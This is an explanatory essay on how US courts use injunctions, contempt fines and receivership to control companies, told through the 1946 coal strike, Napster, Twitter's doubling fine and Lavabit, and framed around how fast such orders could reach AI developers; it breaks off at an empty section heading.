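# Injunctions, contempt and receivership: how courts take control of companies, and how fast they could reach an AI developer

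## The powers a court has over a company

A court in the United States can override a company's directors and officers. It can order the company to do something or to stop doing it, punish the company and its officers if they disobey, and put someone else in charge of the business. Most of these powers come from equity, the part of English and American law in which judges order people to act instead of awarding money. Judges have used these powers against railways, labor unions, file-sharing services and cryptocurrency exchanges. Plaintiffs in suits from 2026 have asked judges to use them against AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

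### Order, penalty, replacement

The injunction, a court order to do something or to stop doing it, is the mildest of these tools. A temporary restraining order (TRO) is an emergency injunction that lasts days, and a judge may grant it ex parte, meaning at one side's request without hearing the other. A preliminary injunction follows a hearing and lasts until the court decides the case. A permanent injunction comes with the final judgment. All of them leave the company's managers in their jobs, so the people whose conduct led to the lawsuit must carry out the order.

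If a company or its officers disobey a court order, the judge can hold them in contempt. In civil contempt, the judge imposes a fine or jail term that ends when the defendant complies, or orders the defendant to compensate the injured party. In criminal contempt, the judge punishes past disobedience, and the defendant has the protections of a criminal trial, including proof beyond a reasonable doubt and, where the penalty is serious, a jury. Jail terms can apply to a corporation's officers but not to the corporation itself.

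Chief Justice Fred Vinson wrote for the Supreme Court in *United States v. United Mine Workers* (1947) that the same act can be both civil and criminal contempt, and that a judge may try both in one proceeding as long as the defendant keeps the protections required for criminal contempt. A fine meant to compensate the plaintiff must be based on evidence of the plaintiff's actual loss. When setting a fine meant to force compliance, the judge weighs how much harm further disobedience threatens and whether the fine is likely to work. For a fine meant to punish or to force compliance, the judge must also consider what the defendant can afford, so a rich company should expect a larger fine than a poor one for the same defiance.

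A court's most severe power over a company is to replace its management, which it can do by appointing a receiver, a person who takes control of the company or its property and answers to the court. The order of appointment sets the receiver's powers. A receiver with a broad order may, on the first day, take possession of the offices, records and bank accounts, change the locks and passwords, dismiss the executives, and hire lawyers and accountants to find out what the company owns. A receiver with a narrow order may only hold a single asset.

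A Chapter 11 trustee does a similar job inside a bankruptcy reorganization. By default, the company's own management stays in charge, and the company is called a debtor in possession. A trustee takes over only when the court finds grounds under bankruptcy law to remove that management. The trustee's authority comes mainly from statute, so the judge does not have to write it from scratch. From the first day, a trustee may run the business, take over its property and investigate its former managers. A trustee also controls the company's attorney-client privilege, and can therefore read and disclose what the former managers told the company's lawyers. Sales outside the ordinary course of business still need the judge's approval.

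A receiver or trustee can fire employees on the first day but cannot stop them from resigning. This limits what the appointment can achieve in a company whose value depends on what a few specialists know.

Federal judges also have a more limited option than replacing a company's whole management. Rule 70 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, reprinted in *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies* (Elias, Muller, Rantanen and colleagues, 2026), applies when a judgment requires a party to perform a specific act and the party fails to do it in time. The court may then appoint another person to do it at the disobedient party's expense, and the act has the same legal effect as if the party had done it. This works well for signing a deed or handing over a document, but less well for acts that need the company's own expertise.

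### Who may ask

A court cannot use any of these powers until someone brings it a case. The US Constitution gives federal courts authority over "cases" and "controversies", and judges interpret those words to require a real dispute, brought by someone with a stake in it. A judge who reads in the newspaper that a company is about to do something dangerous cannot act until a plaintiff files a complaint, identifies a legal right and asks for a remedy. Judges have more freedom once a case is open. They can, for example, start a criminal contempt prosecution against someone who disobeys their orders, even if neither party asks for one.

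Governments are the most powerful plaintiffs. A federal agency usually sues under a statute that defines the violation and often the remedies. For example, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices the sale of investments, can ask a federal judge directly for an injunction against a suspected fraud. An injured party, such as a competitor whose copyrighted work the company has copied, sues over its own injury. A shareholder typically sues on the company's behalf against directors who have harmed it, or asks a state court to step in when the board is too deadlocked to govern. A creditor can ask for a receiver to protect property that secures a debt, and creditors acting together can force a company that is not paying its debts into bankruptcy.

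Each plaintiff brings a limited grievance, and the remedy has to match it. A creditor sues to get paid, so the judge has little reason to rule on whether a product is safe. Only a government has general authority to sue a company for the public's benefit, and a government agency can do only what its statute allows.

### Winning an order before trial

Trials take months or years, so a plaintiff needs a preliminary injunction to stop a company sooner. The modern test for one comes from a dispute over US Navy training exercises off southern California. Environmental groups said the type of sonar used in the exercises caused hearing loss and other injuries in marine mammals, and they sued because the Navy had not prepared a full environmental impact statement. A federal district judge first banned the sonar from the exercises altogether. After an appeals court called the ban too broad, the judge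 replaced it with six restrictions, including one that required the Navy to switch the sonar off whenever a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards of a vessel.

The Supreme Court threw out the two restrictions that the Navy challenged. Chief Justice John Roberts (2008), in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.*, held that a plaintiff must establish four things:

- It is likely to succeed on the merits, that is, to win the case.
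- It is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order. (Harm is irreparable when money paid later would not make up for it.)
- The balance of equities, meaning the hardship to each side, tips in its favor.
- An injunction is in the public interest.

The lower courts had required plaintiffs with a strong case to show only a "possibility" of irreparable harm. Roberts called that standard too lenient and described a preliminary injunction as an extraordinary remedy that no plaintiff can claim as of right. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, in dissent, preferred a sliding scale on which a very strong legal claim can make up for less certain harm. The difference matters most for plaintiffs who fear a disaster, because they may have good legal arguments but be unable to show that the disaster is probable.

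But the plaintiffs in *Winter* lost on the last two parts of the test. The majority assumed for the sake of argument that the sonar did irreparable harm, and it did not decide whether the plaintiffs would win their case. It held that the Navy's need for realistic training outweighed any such injury, relying on sworn statements from senior officers and on the President's finding that the training was "essential to national security". Roberts added that military interests do not always prevail. Even so, a defendant whose work the armed forces or the President calls vital starts with a considerable advantage.

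Roberts also thought it relevant that the Navy had trained with sonar in those waters for 40 years, and he distinguished the case from one about a new kind of activity with completely unknown effects. A plaintiff challenging a new technology can use that distinction but must still prove that harm is likely. The environmental statute required the Navy to prepare a report but did not require it to give up sonar, so Roberts concluded that even a complete victory at trial would not have justified a similar permanent injunction. A plaintiff who proves that a company skipped a procedural step may therefore get only an order to complete that step.

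When even a hearing would come too late, Rule 65 allows a judge to grant a TRO without notice to the other side. The plaintiff must set out specific facts, under oath, which clearly show that immediate and irreparable injury will occur before the other side can be heard. The plaintiff's lawyer must certify in writing any efforts made to give notice and the reasons why the court should not require it. The order must state the date and hour it was issued and explain why the injury is irreparable.

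An ex parte TRO expires when the judge specifies, at most 14 days after its entry. The judge may extend it for good cause for a like period, so 28 days is the practical limit unless the restrained party agrees to more. The judge must schedule the preliminary injunction hearing for the earliest possible time, ahead of nearly all other business. Before that hearing, the restrained company may ask the court to dissolve or change the order on two days' notice to the plaintiff, or less if the judge allows.

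The plaintiff must also put up security, in an amount the judge considers proper to cover the defendant's losses if it turns out to have been wrongly restrained. The amount is hard to predict because it is left to the judge. This can be a serious obstacle for a private plaintiff trying to stop a large business, since a few weeks' lost revenue may exceed everything the plaintiff owns. The United States and its agencies do not have to put up security, which is one more reason a government can move faster than a private party.

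### Who must obey, and how an order is suspended

Under Rule 65(d), an injunction binds the parties, their officers, agents, servants, employees and attorneys, and anyone else "in active concert or participation" with them. All of these people must have actual notice of the order, but a process server doesn't have to deliver it. The rule accepts notice "by personal service or otherwise", so an email can be enough.

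A chief executive cannot escape an order against the company by leaving the forbidden act to a subordinate, and the subordinate cannot argue in defense that the order named only the company. Outsiders also risk contempt if they knowingly help violate the order. Suppose a judge orders a firm to shut down a service that runs on rented computers. The provider of those computers is not a party to the case, but it risks contempt if it learns of the order and then helps the firm keep the service running. An outsider who acts independently or does not know about the order does not risk contempt.

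The wording of the order matters just as much. The same rule requires an injunction to state its terms specifically and describe the required or forbidden acts in reasonable detail, without referring to the complaint or another document. A judge who wants to stop a technical activity therefore has to define that activity in the order itself. A company's lawyers will look for ways to comply with the wording while defeating its purpose, and in an emergency there may not be time to draft an order that prevents this.

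A company that loses will usually appeal, but an appeal alone does not suspend an injunction. The company also needs a stay, a court order that suspends the injunction. It normally asks the judge who issued the injunction before asking the appeals court. The U.S. Supreme Court restated the test for a stay in *Nken v. Holder* (2009), a deportation case. A court considers whether the applicant has made a strong showing that it is likely to succeed, whether it will suffer irreparable injury without a stay, whether a stay will substantially injure the other parties, and where the public interest lies.

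These questions resemble the ones in *Winter*, but now the company must show that obeying the order would do it irreparable harm. The first two factors matter most, and a bare possibility is not enough for either. When the opposing party is the government, the last two merge, because the government's interest counts as the public's. No one has a right to a stay, even after proving irreparable injury, but appeals courts do grant stays of orders they consider too broad or too hasty. In 2007 the Navy won a stay of the first sonar ban, so its exercises could continue during the appeal.

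### Who carries the order out

Judges have no staff who could run or close a business, so the company's own people do almost all of the work of carrying out an injunction. The company's lawyers receive the order and tell the executives, who tell the employees, and someone in accounting or engineering then does what it requires. These people have a personal reason to comply, because the order binds them by name or by position and they could face contempt.

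When a company's managers will not cooperate, outside firms can often carry out a court's order without their help. A bank that has notice of an order freezing an account gains nothing by letting the customer empty it and risks a great deal. Much the same is true of a landlord, an internet provider or a supplier of computing services. A receiver therefore tends to contact such firms first. Controlling the bank account also gives the receiver control of the payroll.

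A court's last resort is force. Under Rule 70, the clerk can issue writs to seize a disobedient party's property or to give the winning side possession of something it has won. The US Marshals Service, a law-enforcement agency inside the Department of Justice, carries out these writs and arrests people a judge orders jailed. Marshals can open a locked building and remove equipment, but they cannot operate what they find there. They also belong to the executive branch, so a court that relies on them needs the administration's cooperation.

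### The coal strike of 1946

The fight between the US government and the United Mine Workers union shows the whole sequence from emergency order to compliance. In the autumn of 1946 the government was operating most of the country's soft-coal mines, which it had seized earlier that year under a wartime law to keep production going. In May it had signed a labor agreement with the union's president, John L. Lewis. On November 15 Lewis gave notice that the union was terminating the agreement at midnight on November 20. The miners would not work without a contract, so the notice was in effect a call to strike.

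The government denied that Lewis could end the agreement by himself, and it sued on Monday, November 18. As Vinson recounted, the district court immediately issued a TRO without notice to the union, and the government served it the same day. The order told Lewis and the union to stop keeping the termination notice in effect and to stop encouraging a strike. It was to expire on November 27, when Judge T. Alan Goldsborough would hold a hearing on a preliminary injunction.

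Lewis and the union ignored the order. They had about two and a half days before the strike deadline to ask the judge to dissolve it, but they filed nothing. By midnight on November 20 most of the nation's soft-coal production had stopped. The next day the government asked the court to hold them in contempt. The defendants' lawyers eventually challenged the court's power to issue the order at all, citing the Norris-LaGuardia Act of 1932, which had taken away the federal courts' authority to issue injunctions in most labor disputes. Goldsborough extended the TRO, heard two days of argument and rejected the challenge on November 29. At the contempt trial that followed, the government called eight witnesses and the defendants called none. On December 3 he found Lewis and the union guilty of both civil and criminal contempt, and on December 4, sixteen days after the suit began, he fined Lewis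 $10,000 and the union $3.5 million.

According to TIME's cover story on the hearing, the larger figure came from the government's lawyer, John Sonnett, who proposed a fine of $250,000 for each of the 14 days of the strike. That was a tenth of the revenue he estimated the government was losing each day. The union had about $13.5 million in its treasury, so the fine would have taken roughly a quarter of it. Sonnett thought jail would make Lewis a martyr, so he did not ask for it. Goldsborough said only prison would suffice for Lewis himself, but followed Sonnett's advice.

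Lewis called off the strike on December 7, 19 days after the order he had defied. The fine alone does not explain his decision, because he and the union had appealed and the contempt judgments were on hold, so nobody was about to collect the money. TIME described other pressures on him that week. President Truman was preparing a radio address, layoffs in steel, cars and railways had turned other unions against the strike, and nearly 33,000 men were digging coal in spite of it. The Navy had announced plans to move power shovels into the strip mines. But the miners went back when Lewis told them to, and the court's practical influence over several hundred thousand men came from its hold on the one person whose instructions they followed.

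The Supreme Court took the case on December 9 without waiting for the appeals court, and ruled on March 6, 1947. Vinson held that the Norris-LaGuardia Act did not prevent the government from seeking an injunction against workers in mines it was running. He added that the criminal convictions would have stood even if the Act had applied. A court can preserve existing conditions while it works out whether it has authority over a dispute, and people who decide that question for themselves do so at their own risk. When a court has jurisdiction over the subject and the parties, the parties must obey its order until a court reverses it through "orderly and proper proceedings", even if the statute behind the order is unconstitutional.

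Vinson allowed a small exception where a court's claim to jurisdiction is frivolous. Justice Felix Frankfurter thought the Act did forbid this injunction, yet he voted to uphold the criminal contempt conviction. In his view, a party may disregard an order as if it were "a letter to a newspaper" only when the court is so plainly outside its role that it is merely usurping the forms of a court.

The rule does not extend to civil contempt in the same way. If a higher court later finds that the injunction was wrong, the plaintiff loses any civil fine based on it, but the criminal penalty for disobeying it remains. A company that believes an order is unlawful therefore has a strong reason to comply first and seek a stay at once. If it obeys and later wins, it may recover something from the plaintiff's security.

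The justices left Lewis's fine unchanged. A majority considered $700,000 enough punishment for the union and made the other $2.8 million of its fine conditional. The union would owe that amount unless it complied fully within five days of the Court's formal mandate, which meant withdrawing the November notice unconditionally and telling its members so. Lewis did both on March 19, according to *U.S. Miners' Leader Bows to Decision of Supreme Court* (1947) in the New Zealand newspaper *Grey River Argus*. Neither court had decided whether he was entitled to end the agreement, the question on which the whole lawsuit rested.

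Goldsborough was less trusting, and when another stoppage broke out that spring, he ruled that the union might still have to pay the full $3.5 million if it did not act in good faith. TIME's *Labor April Thaw* reported that Lewis soon ordered his men back to work, and that the government announced it would send undercover FBI agents into the coalfields to check on their good faith. Lewis and the union eventually paid $710,000 for their defiance in 1946. The *Wanganui Chronicle*'s *U.S. Mineworkers Pay Huge Fine* (1949) reported that they had just paid another $1.42 million for disobeying a court order to end a strike in 1948.

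## Napster: an order that shut down a running online service

A company that runs an online service may have to rebuild its software to obey an injunction, whereas John L. Lewis could obey his by withdrawing a letter. The judge then has to check whether the new software works. Napster, a California start-up whose users swapped music files without paying for them, received an order of this kind in 2001. Record companies had sued it in December 1999, and 19 months later a judge told Napster to keep its downloads switched off.

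Napster stored no music itself. Chief Judge Marilyn Hall Patel (2000) described how the service worked in *A & M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.* A user installed the company's free program and chose a folder of songs to share. When the user logged on, the program sent the names of those files to Napster's servers, which added them to a searchable index. If someone else searched for one of the songs, the servers passed on the internet address of the computer that held it, and the song traveled directly between the two computers. When a user logged off, the servers removed that user's file names from the index.

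A court could not practically pursue Napster's users, because they did not have to give their real names and Napster expected to have 75 million of them by the end of 2000. But they needed Napster's servers to find songs, and a court could easily reach the company. It had an office in San Mateo, executives who had testified under oath, and a venture capital investor that had just paid $13 million for a fifth of the business. A judge who controlled the company could stop the copying on its system, much as the judge in the coal strike had reached the miners through Lewis.

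### The first order and the stay

A&M Records and 17 other record companies sued Napster on December 6, 1999, claiming that it was legally responsible for its users' copyright infringement. On July 26, 2000, Patel granted a preliminary injunction and gave the company until midnight on July 28 to comply. She published her full reasons on August 10.

The plaintiffs had strong evidence. Their expert sampled 1,150 files and found that copyright holders owned or administered the rights to 87 percent of them. Napster's staff had written in an internal document that users "are exchanging pirated music". The law also helped the plaintiffs, because Patel ruled eight years before *Winter* and could presume irreparable harm once they showed that they were likely to win.

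Patel's order forbade Napster to copy or distribute the plaintiffs' music without permission, or to help others do so. It covered every work the plaintiffs owned, including those they had not yet listed, and left Napster to work out how to comply. Napster's executives said they could not separate the plaintiffs' songs from the rest and would have to exclude all music. The plaintiffs' technical expert replied that the company could compile a list of authorized songs and let users share only files whose names matched it. Patel did not need to settle this dispute, because she wrote that the court had to protect the copyrights even if Napster could not run its index without helping infringers.

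The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, stayed the injunction on July 28, hours before the deadline. IT World Canada reported that the judges thought Napster had raised "substantial questions" about the merits and the form of the order. The record companies posted their $5 million security the same day.

Given two days' warning, users rushed to stock up on songs before the deadline, according to Lynch's *Napster ruling creates MP3 frenzy*. A developer of AudioGnome, a Napster clone planned for release a few weeks later, said his team sped up its work after Patel's order, according to NNBW's *Napster wins stay in federal appeals court*.

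### Why the order was too broad

On February 12, 2001, the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed with Patel in *A&M Records v. Napster* that the record companies were likely to win and that an injunction was justified. But it held that her order went too far, because it made Napster alone responsible for ensuring that nobody copied any of the plaintiffs' works.

The judges based this on the two kinds of liability in the case. A company is liable for contributing to infringement only if it has reasonable knowledge of specific infringing files, knows or should know that they are available on its system, and fails to act. Running a system that people can misuse is not enough. A company can also be liable for failing to police users it has the power to control, but Napster's power was limited because it could see only the names of files, which users chose, and not their contents. The court therefore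 required the plaintiffs to notify Napster of their works and of files containing them. Napster then had to police its index "within the limits of the system".

The court kept the stay in place until Patel rewrote the order. It refused to let Napster pay royalties instead of facing an injunction, because royalties would force the record companies to do business with a firm that had profited from infringing their rights. It also refused to increase the plaintiffs' security, although Napster now claimed to be worth $1.5 billion to $2 billion. Patel had valued it at $60 million to $80 million.

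Patel issued the new injunction on March 5. Its terms appear in *Metallica v. Napster, Inc.* (2001), the version of the order she prepared for companion suits by the band Metallica and the rapper Dr. Dre in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. For each work, the plaintiffs had to supply the title, the artist and the name of at least one file on Napster that contained it, and certify that they controlled the rights. Napster then had three business days to block the work. Whenever users logged on, it had to check the names of their files before adding those names to the index.

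Patel saw that a blocked file could come back under a different name as soon as another user logged on, so protection limited to specific file names would be "illusory". She therefore required both sides to look for variations in spelling. She also let the plaintiffs give notice of popular artists' recordings before their release. Napster had to report on its compliance within five business days. If the parties disagreed about what the technology could do, they could ask for a hearing and she could appoint an independent expert, but the injunction would stay in force in the meantime. CBS News noted that the order did not specify what would happen if Napster could not comply, beyond a possible further hearing.

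### The dispute over 99 percent

In its March 2001 compliance report, Napster described a filter that compared file names with a list of artists and titles. The company had entered about 26,000 artist-title pairs, along with variant spellings. In its third report, which covered the second half of March, Napster stated that the number of files listed per user had dropped by more than half in less than three weeks. The plaintiffs filed a report arguing that Napster was not complying. Both sides could be right about the facts, because Napster counted what its filter had removed, while the plaintiffs looked for what remained.

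Patel appointed an expert, A.J. Nichols, to judge the technology. At a hearing in April, she declined to order a different filter until she had Nichols's opinion, according to the music trade publication HITS Daily Double. Nichols had earlier served as a neutral expert in a lawsuit between Sun Microsystems and Microsoft.

Napster then built a filter that identified recordings by their sound, a technique called audio fingerprinting, so renaming a file no longer hid it. The company cut off all downloads on July 1 after finding a problem with its latest filtering software, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Napster Acts to Relaunch Song Service* (2001). (HITS Daily Double's *Napster Gets Some "Very Bad News"* gives the date as July 3.) Users could still search the index but could not copy anything.

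On July 11, at a closed hearing, Napster said it was ready to restart and that its new filter was 99.4 percent effective. Nichols told Patel that the filter still had trouble matching users' files to the 950,000 songs the plaintiffs had identified. Patel ordered the company to keep downloads off until she was satisfied, and told it to get "down to zero", or as close as humanly possible. Napster's lawyer, Steven Cohen, said the engineers would never reach zero because "humans aren't perfect", according to Stereophile's *Last Gasp for Napster?*.

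The 99.4 percent figure means little without knowing what Napster counted. If the filter missed 0.6 percent of the songs on the plaintiffs' list, users could still get about 5,700 of them. If it missed 0.6 percent of attempted transfers, then at the 10,000 files a second that Napster had reported in 2000, 60 would get through every second. Users who learn which songs get past a filter will also look for those songs, so a test on a fixed sample can make the filter seem better than it is.

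Napster appealed, arguing that Patel had invented a "zero tolerance" standard that was not in the March injunction. Judge Robert Beezer (2002), writing for the appeals court in *A&M Records v. Napster*, rejected the argument. He wrote that the standard applied only to works of which the plaintiffs had given proper notice, and that for those works Napster had to do "everything feasible". That requirement is easier to defend than a demand for perfection, but harder to check. An expert can measure how many songs get through a filter, but deciding whether more engineering could feasibly reduce that number requires judgment.

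Beezer also rejected the complaint that the injunction was too vague to satisfy Rule 65(d), because the order required Napster to search its index for named works and block them. The 2001 opinion had tied Napster's duties to the way its system then worked, but Beezer allowed Patel to insist on fingerprinting. A judge may modify a preliminary injunction in light of new facts, and the first filter had failed. He also found nothing wrong with her use of Nichols. She had said at the July hearing that Nichols would tell her when the filter was good enough, but Nichols had never issued findings or legal conclusions on his own.

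Patel did not need an expert to know whether downloads were off, because anyone with the program could log on and try to copy a song. Nichols's work was necessary only because the March injunction let Napster continue the lawful part of its business, and an outsider could not easily tell how well the company was separating that part from the unlawful part. Even a complete halt can be hard to verify if the activity takes place entirely on a company's own computers, as it does in the AI training that plaintiffs asked judges to stop in 2026.

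### Where the time went

The shutdown order came 583 days after the complaint. For about a third of that time, the first injunction was on hold and the appeal was undecided.

| Stage | Dates | Days | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint to first injunction | December 6, 1999 to July 26, 2000 | 233 | 40% |
| Time allowed for compliance | July 26 to 28, 2000 | 2 | under 1% |
| Stay, until the appeals ruling | July 28, 2000 to February 12, 2001 | 199 | 34% |
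| Redrafting, with the stay still in force | February 12 to March 5, 2001 | 21 | 4% |
| Supervised filtering | March 5 to July 11, 2001 | 128 | 22% |

The government had obtained its order against Lewis on the day it sued. The record companies needed 233 days to get theirs, partly because they had to prove a new kind of case. Napster also spent some of the spring of 2000 asking Patel to rule that a federal safe harbor for internet providers protected it, and she refused in May.

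The first injunction would have worked faster than the narrower one that replaced it. Napster's executives said they would have to close the service to obey it, and closing a service takes minutes. But its breadth helped Napster win a stay, and the plaintiffs went 220 days without an order they could enforce. The narrower injunction stayed in force while both sides appealed it, but Patel then had to supervise Napster's filtering for four months. A broad order can therefore delay a halt, even though a judge who wants a quick one may be tempted to forbid as much as possible.

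The appeals court stayed the shutdown order about a week after Patel issued it in July, as HITS Daily Double's *Napster's Nine Lives* reported, although the March injunction still applied. The order therefore kept the service off for a week at most, and Napster's own choices mattered more over the following eight months. Napster could have restarted downloads with its new filter, but it kept them off, and its lawyer said the company was pressing ahead with a paid membership service. The filters had removed much of the music that attracted people, and the company wanted licenses from the plaintiffs for its new service. The appeals court heard argument on December 10, 2001, and upheld both the March injunction and the shutdown order in late March 2002. *Napster to Remain Offline, Court Says* (Hyman, 2002) reported that the service was still offline.

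### Where the users went

In August 2000 Patel doubted that an injunction would destroy Napster's user base. She wrote that any users who switched to services such as Gnutella while Napster was off would probably come back, because Napster claimed to offer more music and better search tools. Gnutella had no central index. Each user's computer passed search requests on to others, so no company ran servers that a judge could order closed.

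By the following summer her prediction looked wrong. An analyst told the Los Angeles Times that users began leaving when the filters cut the number of songs, and the newspaper reported that they left faster once downloads stopped. Another analyst said that several other unauthorized sources of free music had boomed in recent months and that the shutdown would speed their growth. These are analysts' impressions, not counts of users, but the reason they gave is plausible. The record companies had been slow to offer a legal alternative. Pressplay, one of the main services they were preparing, had licenses for only about half of the most popular songs.

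Patel's injunction did not bind programmers who independently released competing programs, so users could move to those. Hilden (2001), in *The Ninth Circuit's Napster Decision*, asked whether a court should issue a ruling that it cannot enforce broadly because the technology will spread anyway. The answer depends on what the plaintiff wants. Record companies lose money on each copied song, so they gain something if the largest service closes and copying becomes less convenient. Someone who needs an activity to stop everywhere gains much less from an order against one company, and may be worse off if the activity moves to people who are harder to find.

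The record companies had to start again with the newer file-sharing programs, whose distributors they and the film studios sued in October 2001. In June 2005, almost four years after Napster went offline, the Supreme Court held in *MGM v. Grokster* that companies promoting such software for infringement can be liable for what its users copy.

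## Twitter, Apple and Martin Armstrong: fines and jail for disobedience

Patel got Napster's downloads switched off without fining the company or jailing anyone. Other judges have faced defendants who refused outright, or who followed an order's wording while defeating its purpose. In 2023 Twitter withheld a user's data until a judge threatened it with a fine that doubled every day. It then complied in about two days. Apple spent 15 months under an injunction before a judge found it in contempt, and it was still fighting that finding in November 2026. Martin Armstrong, who ran a group of investment companies, spent seven years in jail without handing over the gold and rare coins a court had ordered him to return.

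The severity of the penalty does not explain these differences, because Armstrong yielded the least despite suffering the most. Twitter had to do one clearly defined thing and lost little by doing it. Apple could argue about what its order required. Armstrong's order was clear, but the court could not find the gold without his help.

### A fine that doubled every day

On January 17, 2023, federal prosecutors investigating interference with the transfer of power after the 2020 election obtained a search warrant for data from Donald Trump's Twitter account. Judge Florence Pan recounted the dispute in *In re Sealed Case* (2023), written for the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. The warrant gave Twitter until January 27 to hand over the data. A separate nondisclosure order barred Twitter from telling anyone about the warrant, including Trump, for 180 days.

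The prosecutors lost two days because Twitter's website for legal requests was not working. They served the papers through it on January 19. On January 25, Twitter's lawyer told them she had not heard of the warrant, but she confirmed that the company had preserved the available data. On February 1, after the deadline had passed, Twitter refused to hand over anything. It argued that the nondisclosure order violated its First Amendment right to communicate with its customer, and it wanted a ruling on that order before it obeyed the warrant, which it did not contest.

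The next day Twitter asked the court to lift the nondisclosure order, and the government asked for a contempt hearing. Chief Judge Beryl Howell scheduled the two requests separately, setting the contempt hearing for February 7 and giving the parties until February 23 to finish their written arguments about the nondisclosure order. At the hearing she refused to suspend the warrant while that dispute was pending, because doing so would let any provider delay a warrant by challenging the nondisclosure order that came with it. Her refusal probably mattered as much as the fine, since Twitter could no longer use its objection to delay compliance. Pan upheld the decision as part of a judge's authority to manage her own cases.

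Howell asked Twitter's lawyer whether the company could produce the records by 5:00 that afternoon. "I believe we are prepared to do that," the lawyer answered. Howell then asked the government what should happen if Twitter failed, and the government proposed a fine that would start at $50,000 a day and double every day. She agreed, noting that Twitter had sold for over $40 billion and that its owner was worth over $180 billion. Twitter's lawyer did not object to the formula.

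Twitter delivered only some of the records by the deadline. It sent more early on February 9, and at a second hearing that day Howell went through the warrant's requirements with both sides and settled the remaining disagreements. Twitter finished at 8:06 that evening, 51 hours late. Howell counted the delay as three days because the fine rose at midnight, and on March 3 she ordered the company to pay $350,000. The government had all the data 23 days after the judge issued the warrant and a week after it asked the court to hold Twitter in contempt.

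### The arithmetic, and its limits

The fine for the nth day under Howell's schedule is $50,000 × 2ⁿ⁻¹. Adding up the days gives a total of

50,000 × (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹) = 50,000 × (2ⁿ − 1) dollars.

| Day | Fine for that day | Total so far | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50,000 | $50,000 | |
| 3 | $200,000 | $350,000 | What Twitter paid |
| 10 | $25.6 million | $51.2 million | |
| 20 | $26.2 billion | $52.4 billion | More than Twitter's $40 billion valuation |
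| 22 | $104.9 billion | $209.7 billion | More than its owner's $180 billion |
| 31 | $53.7 trillion | $107.4 trillion | About a year of the whole world's output |

A flat fine of $50,000 a day would have totaled only $1 million after 20 days and taken almost 2,200 years to reach $40 billion. A large company can treat a flat fine as a business expense. Being rich helps much less against a fine that doubles daily, because the total grows about a thousandfold every ten days. A company worth a thousand times as much as Twitter could disobey the order for only about ten days longer before the fine reached the same share of its value.

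But a judge could not have collected the amounts in the lower half of the table. Pan wrote that a doubling schedule is unusual and would generally be improper without an upper limit on the daily fine. A civil fine must be set to make the defendant comply, not to punish it. She upheld Howell's order on the facts of the case, because Twitter had several chances to object to the formula and never did, its lawyer had assured the judge that it would comply that same afternoon, and $350,000 was not unreasonable for a company of its size. A defendant that objects at the first hearing would have a much stronger appeal.

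Judges have usually imposed far smaller fines. Pan cited fines of $50,000 a day against a company owned by a foreign state and against banks worth billions of dollars, and one of $25,000 a day against a company with annual profits of $190 million. Over a full year, that last fine would have cost the company about 5 percent of its profits. A judge who wanted a stronger penalty could let a fine double daily for ten days and then hold it at $25.6 million a day. After 20 days the company would owe about $307 million, which would hurt almost any business, though a very large one could pay it.

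The judge must also issue an order, find that the defendant disobeyed it, threaten a specified penalty, and then give the defendant a chance to avoid the penalty by complying, which lawyers call purging the contempt. She may collect the money only if the defendant still doesn't comply. The plaintiff has to prove the disobedience by clear and convincing evidence, a stricter standard than most civil claims require. All of this took Howell one afternoon, because nobody disputed that Twitter had missed the deadline.

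Twitter argued afterwards that it had acted in good faith and had done nearly everything required. Pan did not decide whether that could ever be a defense. Even if it could, Twitter would have had to show that it took all reasonable steps to comply, but it received the warrant on January 19 and waited until after the February 7 deadline to ask what parts of it meant.

Twitter had already handed over the data, so the appeals did not delay it. Both courts refused to postpone payment of the fine, so the company paid the money into an account held by the court clerk. On January 16, 2024, the appeals court declined to rehear the case, according to X Corp. (2024), the company into which Twitter had merged. The Supreme Court declined to hear it that October.

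### Lavabit: obeying and then closing

A much smaller fine was enough to force compliance from Lavabit, an encrypted email service in Texas run by its founder, Ladar Levison. In June 2013 a federal court in Virginia ordered the company to help the FBI collect data about one customer's messages. The government later demanded the service's private encryption keys, which would have exposed the traffic of all of its roughly 400,000 users. Levison offered alternatives, but the government rejected them. When Judge Claude Hilton ordered him to hand over the keys, he delivered them on August 2 as an 11-page printout in type so small that it was largely illegible.

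Hilton imposed a fine of $5,000 a day, starting on August 5, until Levison supplied the keys in electronic form. Levison did so on August 7 and closed Lavabit the next day. In April 2014 the federal appeals court for Virginia upheld the contempt finding, mainly because Levison had not raised his legal arguments before Hilton.

The fine got Levison to surrender the keys in two days, about 40 days after the original order. But the FBI had no working service to monitor, because customers could no longer send messages through it. Hilton had ordered Levison to surrender the keys but not to stay in business. An owner who cares more about a principle than about the company can obey such an order and still deny the government much of what it wanted.

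### When a fine needs a jury

Howell and Hilton could impose fines without a jury because the fines were civil. Justice Harry Blackmun drew the line between civil and criminal fines in *Mine Workers v. Bagwell* (1994).

The union was in a long dispute with coal companies in Virginia, and a state judge ordered it to stop unlawful strike activities. A month later he fined it for disobeying and said he would fine it for every future breach. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's official summary of the case, he later imposed more than $64 million in fines, which he called coercive and civil. He reasoned that the union knew the fine for each violation in advance and could avoid it by obeying the order.

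Blackmun rejected that label because every criminal law also announces its penalty in advance and lets people avoid it by obeying. Unless it compensates the plaintiff, a fixed fine for past conduct is civil only if the defendant can still avoid it by complying. The union could not undo its breaches, so the fines were criminal and it was entitled to a jury. Blackmun also stressed that the violations occurred outside the courtroom and over a wide area, under an injunction so detailed that the judge was in effect policing a code of conduct. One official should not write such a code, decide who broke it and set the punishment. By contrast, a fine for each day that a defendant fails to perform a required act is civil, because the defendant can stop it at any time.

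A judge can therefore enforce an order to hand over records more quickly than an order not to repeat an act. Suppose a judge forbids a company to train an AI model and the company trains it over a weekend anyway. A $500 million fine for that weekend would be a punishment, so it would first require a prosecutor, a jury and proof beyond a reasonable doubt. But the judge could order the company to shut down the computers involved and prove it had done so, with a fine for each day of delay. The wording of the original order largely determines which of these the judge can use.

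### Doubt about what an order requires

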